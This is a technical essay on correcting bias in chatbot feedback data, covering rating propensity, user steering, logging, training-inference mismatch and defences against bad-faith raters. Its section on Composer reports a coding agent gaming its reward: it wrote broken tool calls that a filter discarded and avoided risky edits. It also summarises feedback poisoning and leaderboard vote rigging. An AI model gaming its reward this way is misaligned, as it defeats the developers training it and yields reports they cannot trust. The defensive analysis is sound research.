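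The informed model depends on its assumptions being roughly right. Satisfied users in the simulation rated 7% of the time on average, which is exactly the centre of the prior. When satisfied and dissatisfied users rated equally often, the assumed factor of 2.5 was wrong, and the informed estimate was much worse than the raw average. In 50 repetitions at a limit of 10, the model's 95% intervals always contained the true value, but they were typically 40 points wide.

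A developer also has no clear source for these numbers. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from a dashboard by assuming that about half of all answers are good. In the thumbs example, 1.4% of answers receive a thumbs-up, so satisfied users would rate 2.8% of the time, and dissatisfied users would be 30/14, or 2.1, times as likely to rate. But putting those values back into the equations just returns the assumed 50% approval rate. The paper argues that wide priors allow for errors in this guess, but while they make the model less confident, they can't supply the missing information.

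The right values also differ between products. For example, a prior under which dissatisfied users rate more often would shift the estimate in the wrong direction on LaunchCast, where five-star opinions were the most likely to be recorded.

Ratings alone don't determine the rating propensity, so a developer needs other information. The most direct source is a sample in which users didn't choose what to rate, such as the ratings for the random songs. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) argues that a developer should use such a sample in training, because using it only to tune the propensity model leaves bias if a hidden trait affects both whether people rate and what they think. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an earlier method for developers without such a sample.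 The method assumes a limit on how wrong the propensities can be and trains for the worst case within that limit, much as Kallus and Zhou do for sampling.

Information about the raters can help too. *Graph-Preference Learning*, a 2026 paper, deals with people who are over-represented because they are better connected or more active online. It uses known relationships among raters to adjust how much each person's feedback counts. In the paper's experiments, this adjustment recovered the target population's preferences more accurately. The method requires knowing who the raters are and which population they should represent.

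### When the rater has also steered the model

The tests of ImplicitRM and the Cisco model start from a fixed set of prompts and answers and simulate only the decision to give feedback. No user writes a prompt to get a particular answer or asks for another answer to the same prompt. If users could do either, correcting for how likely they are to rate an answer would no longer be enough.

To see why, take the earlier example with answers A and B, but with 10,000 ordinary conversations and 1,000 steered ones. Suppose ordinary users rate 1% of the answers they see, whatever they think of them, while steered users care more about the result and rate 20%. For a learner that ignores the steering text, the estimated approval rates are:

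| Correction | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 99% |
| For the rating propensity only | 67% | 83% |
| For the sampling only | 23% | 80% |
| For both | 64% | 45% |

Correcting for the rating propensity gives the rates the developer would have seen if everyone had rated. B is still ahead on those rates, because most of the users who saw B had steered the model. ImplicitRM has the same limitation if its reward model pools contexts, since even its ideal objective averages over all the answers in the log, whether or not steering produced them.

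This example is also easier than real life because whether people rate depends only on the steering text, so the developer can work out the propensities by counting how often each group rates. Real users who ask for B may rate it when they get it and rephrase the request when they don't. Whether they rate then depends on their opinion, so the ratings are missing not at random even among people who typed the same thing.

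Regeneration links the two selections even more closely. Someone who regenerates until B appears may leave dozens of copies of A unrated. If the log keeps them, ImplicitRM could treat each one as an answer that a passive user probably liked, when the user actually rejected it.

Marlin and colleagues avoided both kinds of selection in their random sample by picking the songs themselves and asking for a rating of each one. If a chatbot asked randomly chosen users to rate the answer on their screen, and they all replied, users would no longer be choosing which answers to rate, but they would still have written the prompts that produced those answers.

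## What should a feedback pipeline log and randomise?

Each correction above needs facts that a feedback log may not contain, such as the steering text, the answers a user rejected, or the chance that a satisfied user would leave a rating. Developers can rarely reconstruct these facts later, but they can record many of them as they happen. They can also randomise where even a complete record would leave several explanations open.

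### Fields and the assumptions they serve

To rule out unmeasured confounding, the log must contain everything that influenced the sampled answer, which means the model's whole input: the user's messages, the system prompt, any remembered facts and all earlier turns. The pipeline should label each part so that a developer who wants π(y|x), the probability of an answer given only the plain question, knows what to leave out.

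The logging policy also depends on the model's version. The documentation of verl, a software library for reinforcement learning, treats whatever produced the data as a separate policy, even if it was the same weights running on different software rather than an older checkpoint. A single answer can also come from several versions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes servers that can load new weights partway through an answer during training, which keeps the later tokens closer to the current model. A pipeline that does this would have to record the version for each token.

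Sampling settings matter because many systems don't draw from all possible tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If the kept tokens add up to 0.9, a token's probability of 0.45 becomes 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, and the excluded tokens get zero. Overlap then fails for every answer that contains an excluded token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes how the model's developers store the permitted tokens at each step and apply the same restriction in training to keep it stable.

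A developer who logs every draw can correct for regeneration. In the earlier log of 1,000 ordinary users and 21 who redrew until they got B, B's apparent approval rate was 71%, but its true rate was 41%. If the log had kept all the draws in order, the developer could have used only each user's first answer, which the user had no chance to select. On average, 20.42 of the 1,021 first answers are B, with 8.42 approvals, or 41%. The other 1,000.58 are A, with 686 approvals. If the 20.58 that users replaced count as disapprovals, A's rate is 69%. Both figures match the true rates. But real users also regenerate out of curiosity, so a developer would have to ask some of them why before counting every replacement as a disapproval.

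The log should also record what prompted each rating, with a separate label for ratings that users volunteer. If a product asks one in a hundred users, picked at random, for a rating, the developer knows the probability that a rating was requested for each answer. Ratings requested only after long conversations cover only those conversations.

| Field | What it allows | What goes wrong without it |
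|---|---|---|
| Full context, with the user's text, system text, memory and earlier turns marked apart | Weights for the plain question, and fair comparisons within a context | Steering text becomes a hidden confounder |
| Model version and sampling settings | The right logging policy for each row | Rows from different policies look alike |
| Each token's probability when the model sampled it | Importance weights | The developer has to estimate or recompute the denominators |
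| Every draw, including regenerated, unrated and failed ones | Correction for regeneration and for the choice of what to rate | Rejected answers disappear |
| What prompted the rating | Estimates of the rating propensity | Requested and volunteered ratings get mixed |
| How the answer appeared, such as all at once or gradually | Comparison of like with like, as consistency requires | Differences in display look like differences in quality |
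| A pseudonymous user identifier | Margins of error that count people, and limits per user | One prolific rater looks like many |

### Why stored probabilities are better than recomputed ones

Sampling probabilities that a developer computes later from the saved context and model may not match the original ones, because the inference software that serves users and the software that trains the model perform the same calculation in different ways, with different rounding. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which the inference software gave a probability of 1 and the training software gave a probability of 0, even with the same weights. At the time, vLLM, a widely used inference program, couldn't directly return the adjusted probabilities from which it sampled, so the researchers modified it to do so.

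Most differences are much smaller. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference in log-probability, but the largest difference in some batches was near 1.0, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one example, the inference software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software ranked a colon and a line break first.

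Small differences between a token's log-probability at inference and in training add up over a long answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured these differences on a model with 7 billion weights. With standard software, a sampled token's log-probability was on average 0.0008 higher at inference than in training. Over 1,000 tokens that comes to 0.8, so the recomputed probability of the answer would typically be too low by a factor of e^0.8, or 2.2, and over 2,000 tokens by a factor of about 5. Importance weights that divide by the recomputed probability would therefore tend to favour long answers.

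Part of the gap comes from the number format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that the gap was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16, another 16-bit format, which stores fewer significant digits. The gap is often larger in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, because a tiny rounding difference can change which weights the model uses. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Composer 2 record which weights the model used when it generated the answer and use the same weights in training.

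To measure the damage, *Diagnosing* built inference software whose probabilities exactly match those of the training software, then trained a model with 30 billion weights on maths problems, once with the new software and once with vLLM. The score on a separate set of competition problems rose to 0.534 with exact matching, but with vLLM it reached 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. Since nothing else differed, this is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin a training run.

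They also compared stored and recomputed probabilities in a smaller model, using a common method that takes several training steps on each batch of answers. The reward in training stayed at about 0.93 with exact matching, but fell to about 0.4 with stored probabilities and almost zero with recomputed ones. Stored probabilities correctly describe how the model sampled the answers, but training still improves the training software's version of the model, and some of that improvement doesn't carry over to the version that writes answers. The problem is smaller for a developer who only wants to estimate V(π), because the inference software can compute both the numerator and the denominator of each weight.

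Developers can reduce the harm in training in several ways, most of which use the ratio of a token's training probability to its sampling probability. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, using mixture-of-experts models that learned from automatically checked maths answers. The table shows the smallest model's average accuracy on five maths tests over three runs. Its accuracy before training was 28.9%.

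| Correction | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.0% |
| Exact ratio | Weights each token by the ratio | 32.5% |
| Truncated importance sampling | Caps the ratio at 2 | 31.4% |
| FP16 | Stores numbers with more significant digits | 31.0% |
| IcePop | Ignores tokens whose ratio is outside fixed limits | 34.2% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | Lowers the cap for tokens to which the model gives a high probability | 34.8% |

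Calibrated importance sampling, their own method, also had the highest average on two larger models, but its lead over IcePop in this test is about as large as the variation between runs. The fixed cap did poorly here, although *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that it stabilises training even when the inference software stores numbers very coarsely. Methods that use the ratio need the sampling probability, which Yu, Zhao and colleagues say must be the raw value from the moment of sampling.

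Like other per-token weights, these corrections ignore how likely the model was to reach the text before each token. In tests by Yu, Wang and colleagues, two reinforcement-learning methods failed at about 12 and 60 times the standard mismatch. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's score for each token, tolerated over 200 times the standard mismatch. Ratings are closer to reinforcement learning because a thumbs-up gives the whole answer a single score. If every answer gets the same score, the updates average to zero only when the answers come from exactly the model being trained.

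### How Composer exploited a filter

A feedback pipeline should keep failed answers in the training data, even though users can't judge work that never ran. Jackson and colleagues describe a problem Cursor had when training Composer, its coding agent, which reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls in a fixed format. The pipeline discarded examples with invalid calls, so they never received a negative reward, and Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor solved the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

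In a simple policy gradient, discarding a row has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. If Composer's reward were like that of Cursor's Tab model, a broken call would have a higher expected reward than a working attempt whenever the attempt's chance of acceptance was below 25%. Cursor chose the zero deliberately for Tab, because showing no suggestion is better than showing a bad one, but in Composer it was an accidental result of the filter.

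Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Users can exploit filters too. If a pipeline drops every answer that a user regenerates, the user can keep an answer out of the training data by asking for another. In both cases, the ratings are missing not at random. A developer can avoid this by keeping the row, recording why it looks unusable, and deciding separately what reward it should get. Similarly, when training Composer 2, Cursor kept answers that ran past the length limit after seeing no benefit from excluding them in small tests. Some other developers exclude such answers, and one group found that answers then grew longer too quickly.

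### Fresh answers and independent raters

Even a complete log can't show how people who never saw an answer would have rated it. To find out, a developer can have the model write fresh answers to the question without any steering text, then ask randomly chosen people to rate them. These raters haven't steered the model, pressed regenerate or chosen which answer to rate.

This takes surprisingly few ratings. With n independent ratings, the standard error of an approval rate m is √(m(1 − m)/n). For a rate of 40% and a standard error of 2 percentage points,

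n = 0.4 · 0.6 / 0.02² = 600.

In the A/B example, 600 independent ratings would clearly show the gap between B's 83% approval in the pooled log and its true 40% approval among ordinary users. Smaller differences need more ratings. A developer needs about 1,500 ratings of each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two answers with approval rates near 40%, at the usual 5% significance level.

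These figures hold only if each rating comes from a different person. If 60 people rate ten answers each, and two ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 600 ratings carry about as much information as 600/(1 + 9 · 0.2), or about 214, independent ones. The standard error rises to 3.3 points. Without user identifiers, the developer wouldn't know this. Refusals also add uncertainty, which asking more people doesn't remove. If a tenth of the people asked don't reply and 40% of the rest approve, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 36% to 46%.

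Six hundred ratings of one answer also measure approval of that answer only. Collecting one rating on each of 600 randomly chosen questions would estimate the model's overall approval with about the same standard error, but would reveal almost nothing about any single question. A chat product receives far too many different questions to collect 600 ratings for each, so independent ratings are more useful for checking a log's estimates than for replacing them.

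Rare answers need a further step. B makes up 2% of the answers to the plain question, so the model would have to write about 30,000 answers to produce 600 of B. The developer could generate that many, show users A and B equally often, and then estimate the model's overall approval using the same weights as for the steered rows in the earlier log. Unlike in that log, where people who liked B had arranged to see it, a random draw would decide who sees B.

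Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* calls randomly allocating prompts and answers across a representative population the gold standard. If a developer assigned prompts this way, doctors and worried parents would sometimes rate answers to each other's questions. Doctors might still like technical answers more than parents do, but they would no longer supply most of the ratings of such answers.

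Even a little randomisation may help. In one experiment with helpful and harmless prompts, mismatching a tenth of the training cases gave the Adversarial reward model over half the improvement it got from full randomisation. The simplest model got only about a fifth of its full improvement, so the benefit depends on the model's design.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also call for targeted interventions, in which developers deliberately vary, separately, answer traits that usually occur together. For example, a developer could write four versions of an answer, technical or plain, with or without sources, and assign them at random. Ordinary data seldom contain such contrasts. In UltraFeedback, truthfulness and following instructions have a correlation of 0.63. A correlation of about that size lowered the reward model's accuracy by 5 points in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's test of weak overlap.

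They also suggest asking raters for their reasons. This would help with the complaints about ignored instructions that importance weighting magnifies. If a user could mark a thumbs-down as "didn't follow my request", the developer would know not to treat it as a rating of the answer to the plain question.

### Pairs that the platform chooses

A product can also randomise during ordinary use, as Chatbot Arena does when it draws the two models for each vote. Chiang and colleagues use the known probability of drawing each pair to weight the votes, so that every pair counts equally in both the Bradley-Terry scores and the win rates.

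How often a site shows each pair of models can change the ranking. Suppose model K beats L in 55% of votes and M in 60%, while L beats M in 80%. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three figures. If every pair counts equally, L comes first, because its win rates add up to 1.25 and K's to 1.15. But if the site shows K against L more than twice as often as each of the other pairs and doesn't correct for it, K comes first. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of error remains even with unlimited votes.

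Arena has good reason to show some pairs more often, and the sampling rule of Chiang and colleagues favours pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. If two pairs have equally variable votes, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear next as a pair with 400. The probabilities change with every vote, so the site has to store them as it goes.

Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, says that the site may show new and leading models more often, and that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. This is true of how the site selects models, provided every pair has some chance of appearing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that Bradley-Terry scores assume an unbiased sample of comparisons. Reweighting can't ensure that for the parts visitors control, including the prompt and whether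 to vote.

Votes are also scarce. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026, the votes on Arena's maths leaderboard were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model. Their method adds predictions of the votes from a language model judge and uses weighted human votes to correct the judge's errors, much like a doubly robust estimator. If the judge is good, a platform can show fewer of the comparisons that are expensive or likely to annoy users. In simulations, this cut costs by up to 53%. But they prove that the platform must continue some random sampling unless the judge is perfect.

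### Designing the pairs for training

A platform that controls the sampling can also choose pairs from which the model learns more. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, propose a rule for this. Half of the time, both answers come from the current model. The other half, one answer comes from a version that exaggerates what tuning has changed so far, and the other from a version that partly undoes it. For each next token, the two versions use probabilities proportional to

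π · (π/π_ref)^β and π · (π_ref/π)^β,

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose tuning has raised a token from 25% to 50%, with a single alternative. With β = 0.1, the exaggerated version gives it about 53% and the other about 47%.

A comparison is most informative when the answers are close enough in quality that either could win, yet different enough that the result shows which way to move the weights in training. Feng and colleagues prove that with the exact version of their sampling rule, the gradient of the DPO loss points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the objective the developer wants to maximise. With ordinary sampling, the two directions can differ.

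The PILAF paper tested its sampling method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using prompts from HH-RLHF and a reward model in place of human raters. In one setting, training alternated between collecting a large set of comparisons and updating the model on them. PILAF matched the other methods' final scores with about 40% less training, and so with fewer labels. Its final model also scored higher than one trained with ordinary sampling and stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 25.0 instead of 35.2. Each pair took about 1.5 times as much compute to generate, which matters little if people do the rating.

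The simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model and never wrote a prompt, so the test doesn't show how well PILAF works when users steer the model. In a chat product, PILAF could make ratings more informative in the contexts users create, but those contexts might still be unusual.

### The costs

Almost every field in the log reveals something about a person. A random identifier used only for feedback would let a developer count ratings per person without a link to the account, but the conversations themselves may reveal who someone is. One compromise is to compute the answer's probability with and without the steering text when the model generates the answer, then delete the conversation soon afterwards. The probabilities would be enough to weight the ratings, but not to train on them. Another option is to remove personal details from the stored text, as Arena does before it shares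 conversations. However, replacing a name with a placeholder will slightly change the probabilities the model gives the text, which is another reason to store the original probabilities.

Storage is a smaller problem. At four bytes per token, the probabilities for a 1,000-token answer take up 4 kilobytes, about as much as the text. Records of which weights a mixture-of-experts model used can be much larger. Keeping every unrated answer could also be expensive, since users rate so few. A developer could instead keep a random 1% of the unrated conversations and count each one 100 times, but should keep in full any draws that came before a rated answer.

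Randomisation gives some users worse answers. If 600 ordinary users see B instead of A, about 180 fewer will approve of their answer. That may be acceptable for the style of a poem but not for medical advice. Using paid raters instead would spare users the worse answers, but like the experts who guessed at users' choices in Pick-a-Pic, paid raters don't know what the asker wanted.

A developer could instead ask randomly selected users to rate the first answer to their own question, provided the question included no steering text. These users know what they wanted and have influenced the answer only by asking. However, the sample leaves out everyone who adds instructions from the start. To learn what they think of ordinary answers, the developer would have to show some of them an answer that ignores their instructions, and they might then mark it down for ignoring them rather than rate the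 answer itself.

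## What limits the influence of users who rate in bad faith?

Correct importance weights remove what a user gains by steering, but they don't correct for dishonest ratings. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the 100 steered conversations come from people who want to promote B, so they always approve of B and disapprove of A. Each conversation has an even chance of producing A or B, so on average it adds 0.5 · 1.96 = 0.98 weighted disapprovals of A and 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.02 weighted approvals of B. Asking the plain question and rating just as dishonestly would add the same amounts on average, because the model answers the plain question with A 98% of the time and B 2% of the time. Even after weighting, the false ratings raise B's estimate from 0.40 to 0.45 and lower A's from 0.70 to 0.64.

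Weighting does make it harder for users who rate in bad faith to put B ahead of A. B only draws level after 300 of these conversations, whereas 37 would be enough to put it ahead without weighting.

### A limit per user

A developer can reduce the damage further by counting people instead of conversations: weight each rating, average the results for each user, and then average across users. Suppose all 100 steered conversations come from one account and the other 1,000 come from different people. The account then adds only as much as one average conversation, and B's estimate is

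(8 + 0.02) / (20 + 0.02) = 0.401.

If the 100 conversations come from 100 accounts, the estimate returns to 0.45. The limit therefore works only as well as the check that each account belongs to a different person.

With a perfect check, B would need ratings from 300 dishonest people to catch up with A, and that number grows in proportion to the number of honest raters. A large log therefore offers protection, but only for questions that many people rate. If 100 ordinary users had rated answers to a question, 30 dishonest ones would be enough for B to catch up.

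The limit also helps with regeneration. If one account rather than 21 people had supplied the regenerated ratings in the earlier example, averaging by user would lower B's approval from 71% to 43% (9/21).

Averaging alone doesn't stop one user from having a large influence. A user could ask for B so firmly that A has only a 1% chance of appearing, regenerate until it does, and press thumbs-down. That rating has a weight of 0.98/0.01 = 98, so it alone lowers A's estimate to 0.64, as far as all 100 steered conversations did. The developer also has to cap each user's total weight, which brings back some of the bias that clipping causes.

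*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in a simulation that roughly a thousand votes could change Chatbot Arena's ranking if the site had no defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast users could vote and a system for spotting malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests. These measures make false votes more expensive, but someone willing to pay can still cast them.

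The other protections differ in what a developer has to assume:

| Protection | Assumption | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per user | Accounts are distinct people | Each person has bounded influence | Heavy users count for less |
| Training that tolerates corruption | At most a known share of the data is false | Bounded loss of quality | Honest data lost, and some error even without an attack |
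| Strategyproof rules | Raters cannot choose what they rate | Lying gains little or nothing | Less accurate learning of what people want |
| Filtering | Bad-faith ratings look different | None against someone who imitates normal users | Unusual but honest users disappear |
| Checks before release | The developer knows where to look | None beyond the questions tested | Staff time and delay |

### Training that tolerates some false data

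*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and alters up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, changing the answers, the verdicts or both. The method fits a reward model, sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood, refits it on the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then looks for a policy that does well under the resulting rewards.

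The possible loss in quality depends on how well the data cover the possible answers. With the best coverage, the loss is roughly proportional to ε, and under weaker conditions it is proportional to √ε or ε^(1/4). For ε = 1%, these are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by factors that grow with the complexity of the task. The proofs assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work.

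Discarding unlikely ratings can backfire when most of the ratings of a rare answer are false. Suppose a developer removes the 100 least likely of the 1,100 ratings in the pooled A/B log. Under the fitted model, disapproval of B is less likely than disapproval of A, so the developer removes the 12 honest disapprovals of B first, then 88 disapprovals of A. B's approval rises from 0.83 to 1.00, and A's from 0.67 to 0.73. The theory excludes such cases by requiring good coverage. Its strongest version requires a measure of coverage to be at least five times ε. In a chat product, however, users affect how often each answer appears, so the developer can't assume good coverage.

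A newer method avoids guessing which verdicts are false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study DPO for a simple model in which an answer's log-probability is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of its features. If an attacker swaps the winner and loser of a comparison, the gradient for that comparison changes by a fixed amount, whose size is

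β · ‖features of one answer − features of the other‖.

The developer can compute this value for each comparison before training, and it doesn't depend on which answer won. The method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the largest values, so any swap that remains does comparatively little harm. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K and its softer version on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the verdicts swapped, and measured the KL divergence from a model trained on clean data. When the attacker swapped the verdicts that had the greatest effect, the divergence fell from 0.155 with ordinary DPO to 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.064 with the softer version. Trim-K suits this attack unusually well because it removes the same comparisons that the attacker targets. When the attacker instead chose swaps to push the model towards a particular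 target, the divergence was 0.118 for a version of Trim-K with a penalty on large weight changes, and 0.130 for the penalty alone.

The developer must also guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, more honest data is wasted. When fewer verdicts were swapped, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack.

In these tests the attacker could only swap verdicts in a finished dataset, but a chat user can also create the comparisons. A true and a false statement about the same thing may differ by a few words, so their features could be similar enough for the pair to survive trimming. Users can also keep adding rows, and Hillel and colleagues found that the number of bad-faith ratings matters more than their share. Limiting the rows each user can add makes it more plausible to assume that the bad-faith share is bounded, since an attacker then needs more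 accounts to increase that share.

### Rules that make lying pointless

Another approach assumes that raters want the model to suit their own preferences, and looks for a strategyproof rule for learning from their ratings. Under such a rule, rating honestly serves each rater at least as well as rating falsely, whatever the other raters do.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under existing methods. In one example, two raters judge answers on two features, such as detail and warmth. The first rater values only detail, and the second values only warmth. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on each feature, while a dry one scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The balanced answer has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth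 as much as they like detail, the balanced answer's total drops to 0.5 and the dry one wins. The first rater's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the learned policy almost worthless.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total, or 1% for 100 raters, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options.

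One method limits the influence of bad-faith raters by estimating how much each rater values each feature of the answers, then taking the median for every feature. It allows for uncertainty by preparing for the worst case. The method assumes that the developer can vary each feature independently, and it allows raters a small gain from lying. Suppose five raters give warmth the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the last rater claims a value of 5 instead, the average rises from 0.3 to 1.2, but the median stays at 0.3.

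With d features and n comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most an amount of the order

κ · √(d/n),

where κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover fewer of the kinds of answer that the final model might give. If everyone is honest, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order

√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy's answers in the same way. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. Chat users rate so few answers that this condition is probably out of reach for most of them.

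The proof assumes that each rater gets a predetermined set of comparisons, so raters can't influence κ, as Kleine Buening and colleagues point out. Chat users can influence it because they write the prompts and decide what to rate. A user who rates answers about only one subject reveals almost nothing about their other preferences, which weakens the limit on what they can gain by lying.

Strategyproofness removes the incentive to lie about preferences, but some harmful ratings are honest. A person who really wants everyone to receive insecure code can report that preference truthfully. The median protects against this person as long as most raters disagree with them.

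*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that raters have an incentive to lie because RLHF takes the strength of their preferences into account. When raters' choices are partly random, RLHF infers how strongly they prefer an answer from how often they choose it, so they can benefit from exaggerating. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that developers should jointly design the incentives, the sampling and the method for combining ratings. Some researchers propose payments that reward honest ratings, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

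### Filtering users and contexts

A filter can remove suspicious ratings before training, but it can't rely on harmful content alone to identify them. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) warns that searching for harmful prompts or answers won't reliably find poisoned feedback. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), poisoned data made a model mention chosen names favourably or unfavourably, and such mentions can look ordinary.

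Instead, a developer could look for contexts that greatly change an answer's probability. In the A/B example, steering makes B 25 times as likely. If the developer removes only the answers that became more than ten times as likely, the 50 steered approvals of B disappear, but the 50 steered disapprovals of A remain. B's estimate is then correct, at 0.40, but A's stays at 0.67. The developer therefore has to remove every rating from such a context, whichever answer the model gave.

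Other filters judge the rater. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model. If people who pay attention choose the strong model's answer with average probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

½ + η · (μ − ½).

With μ = 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the strong model 90% of the time, and a user who picks at random does so 50% of the time. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness, η, from their record and train only on the more attentive users. In tests with 400 simulated users, keeping the most attentive 80% raised the tuned model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. Stricter filters eventually made results worse because they left too little data.

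This method detects carelessness, but a user who rates in bad faith may be careful. Suppose someone votes honestly nine times out of ten, and on their target topic chooses the strong model only 10% of the time. Overall they choose it in 82% of comparisons, which implies an attentiveness of 0.8, above the average of 0.75 in one of Cai and Li's simulated populations. An attentive expert, however, might ask such hard questions that the strong model gives the better answer only 60% of the time, and so receive an estimated attentiveness of 0.25. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, which should help if there are enough experts to form a group.

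Leaderboards have the same weakness. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that when an attacker cast about 20% of their votes normally, a detector's accuracy fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the improvement in rank.

Comparing raters with one another is harder in a chat log than in paid annotation. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from comparisons that several people have judged, and assumes that each comparison has one true preference. Users who rate answers to their own prompts rarely judge the same comparison as anyone else, and they may also disagree because they want different things.

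### Checking the tuned model

A developer can also look for the damage after training and before release. General benchmarks are of little use, since the models in *LLM Hypnosis* kept their scores while learning false claims. Hillel and colleagues call for audits and data cleaning, but they didn't test any defence.

A developer could use the log to list the answers whose positive ratings come mainly from a few accounts or from strongly steered contexts, then compute each answer's probability on the plain question under the old and new models. People would check the answers whose probability rose most. This method finds changes in answers that are too rare to show up in a few samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives 1% of the time, the developer would need to generate about 300 answers. But the probability of one exact wording can miss a false claim that the model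 now expresses in other words, so it makes sense to sample answers as well.

Some changes appear only with prompts that resemble the steering text, so the check should include those prompts. Someone must also decide whether a changed answer is wrong. If several engineers correct the model about a new version of a software library, the log may look much like the log of an attack, and a general fact-checker may not know whether the engineers are right.

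### Who else loses influence

Heavy users are often the best informed. The maintainer of an obscure library might supply 40 of the 45 ratings on questions about it. Averaging by user gives that person one vote in six, even if the other five users are beginners. About 20 people produced most of the HH-RLHF data from vetted workers, so a strict per-user limit would also have greatly reduced the weight of that data.

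A softer limit would weight each account by how many independent ratings its own ratings are worth. With the earlier correlation of 0.2 between one person's ratings, 100 ratings carry as much information as about 4.8 independent ones. Giving the single account in the A/B example a weight of 4.8 instead of 1 would raise B's estimate only from 0.401 to 0.403. This seems a reasonable compromise when most heavy users are honest, although it also gives each false account with 100 ratings nearly five times as much weight.

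A rule based on the median can ignore a minority's strong preferences. Suppose 9 users in 100 rely on screen readers and strongly prefer answers without tables, while the other 91 don't care. The median value of leaving out tables is zero, so the rule ignores the nine completely, even though the others wouldn't mind losing the tables. The accuracy guarantee of Kleine Buening and colleagues depends on the median being close to the average, which it isn't here.

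Filtering for consistency can also change whose views count. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for annotators who gave different scores to similar material. In one dataset, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 on more than half of the pairs of similar items. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

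Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering for consistency improves a reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen for reliable raters in advance. A person determined to promote one answer would presumably pass a consistency test easily.

User identifiers let a developer limit each user's influence, and they can also help people with unusual tastes. Shirali and colleagues prove that a developer can't learn the average preference across different types of user from anonymous comparisons. But if each comparison is linked to a second one from the same person, the developer can partly correct DPO for differences in taste. Deleting the identifiers prevents both the limits and this correction.

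When a filter flags a rating, a developer can send the answer to independent raters and keep the original rating until the results come back. This works for a birthday message, which almost anyone can judge. For the obscure library, the independent raters would need the same expertise as the maintainer whose ratings the filter flagged.
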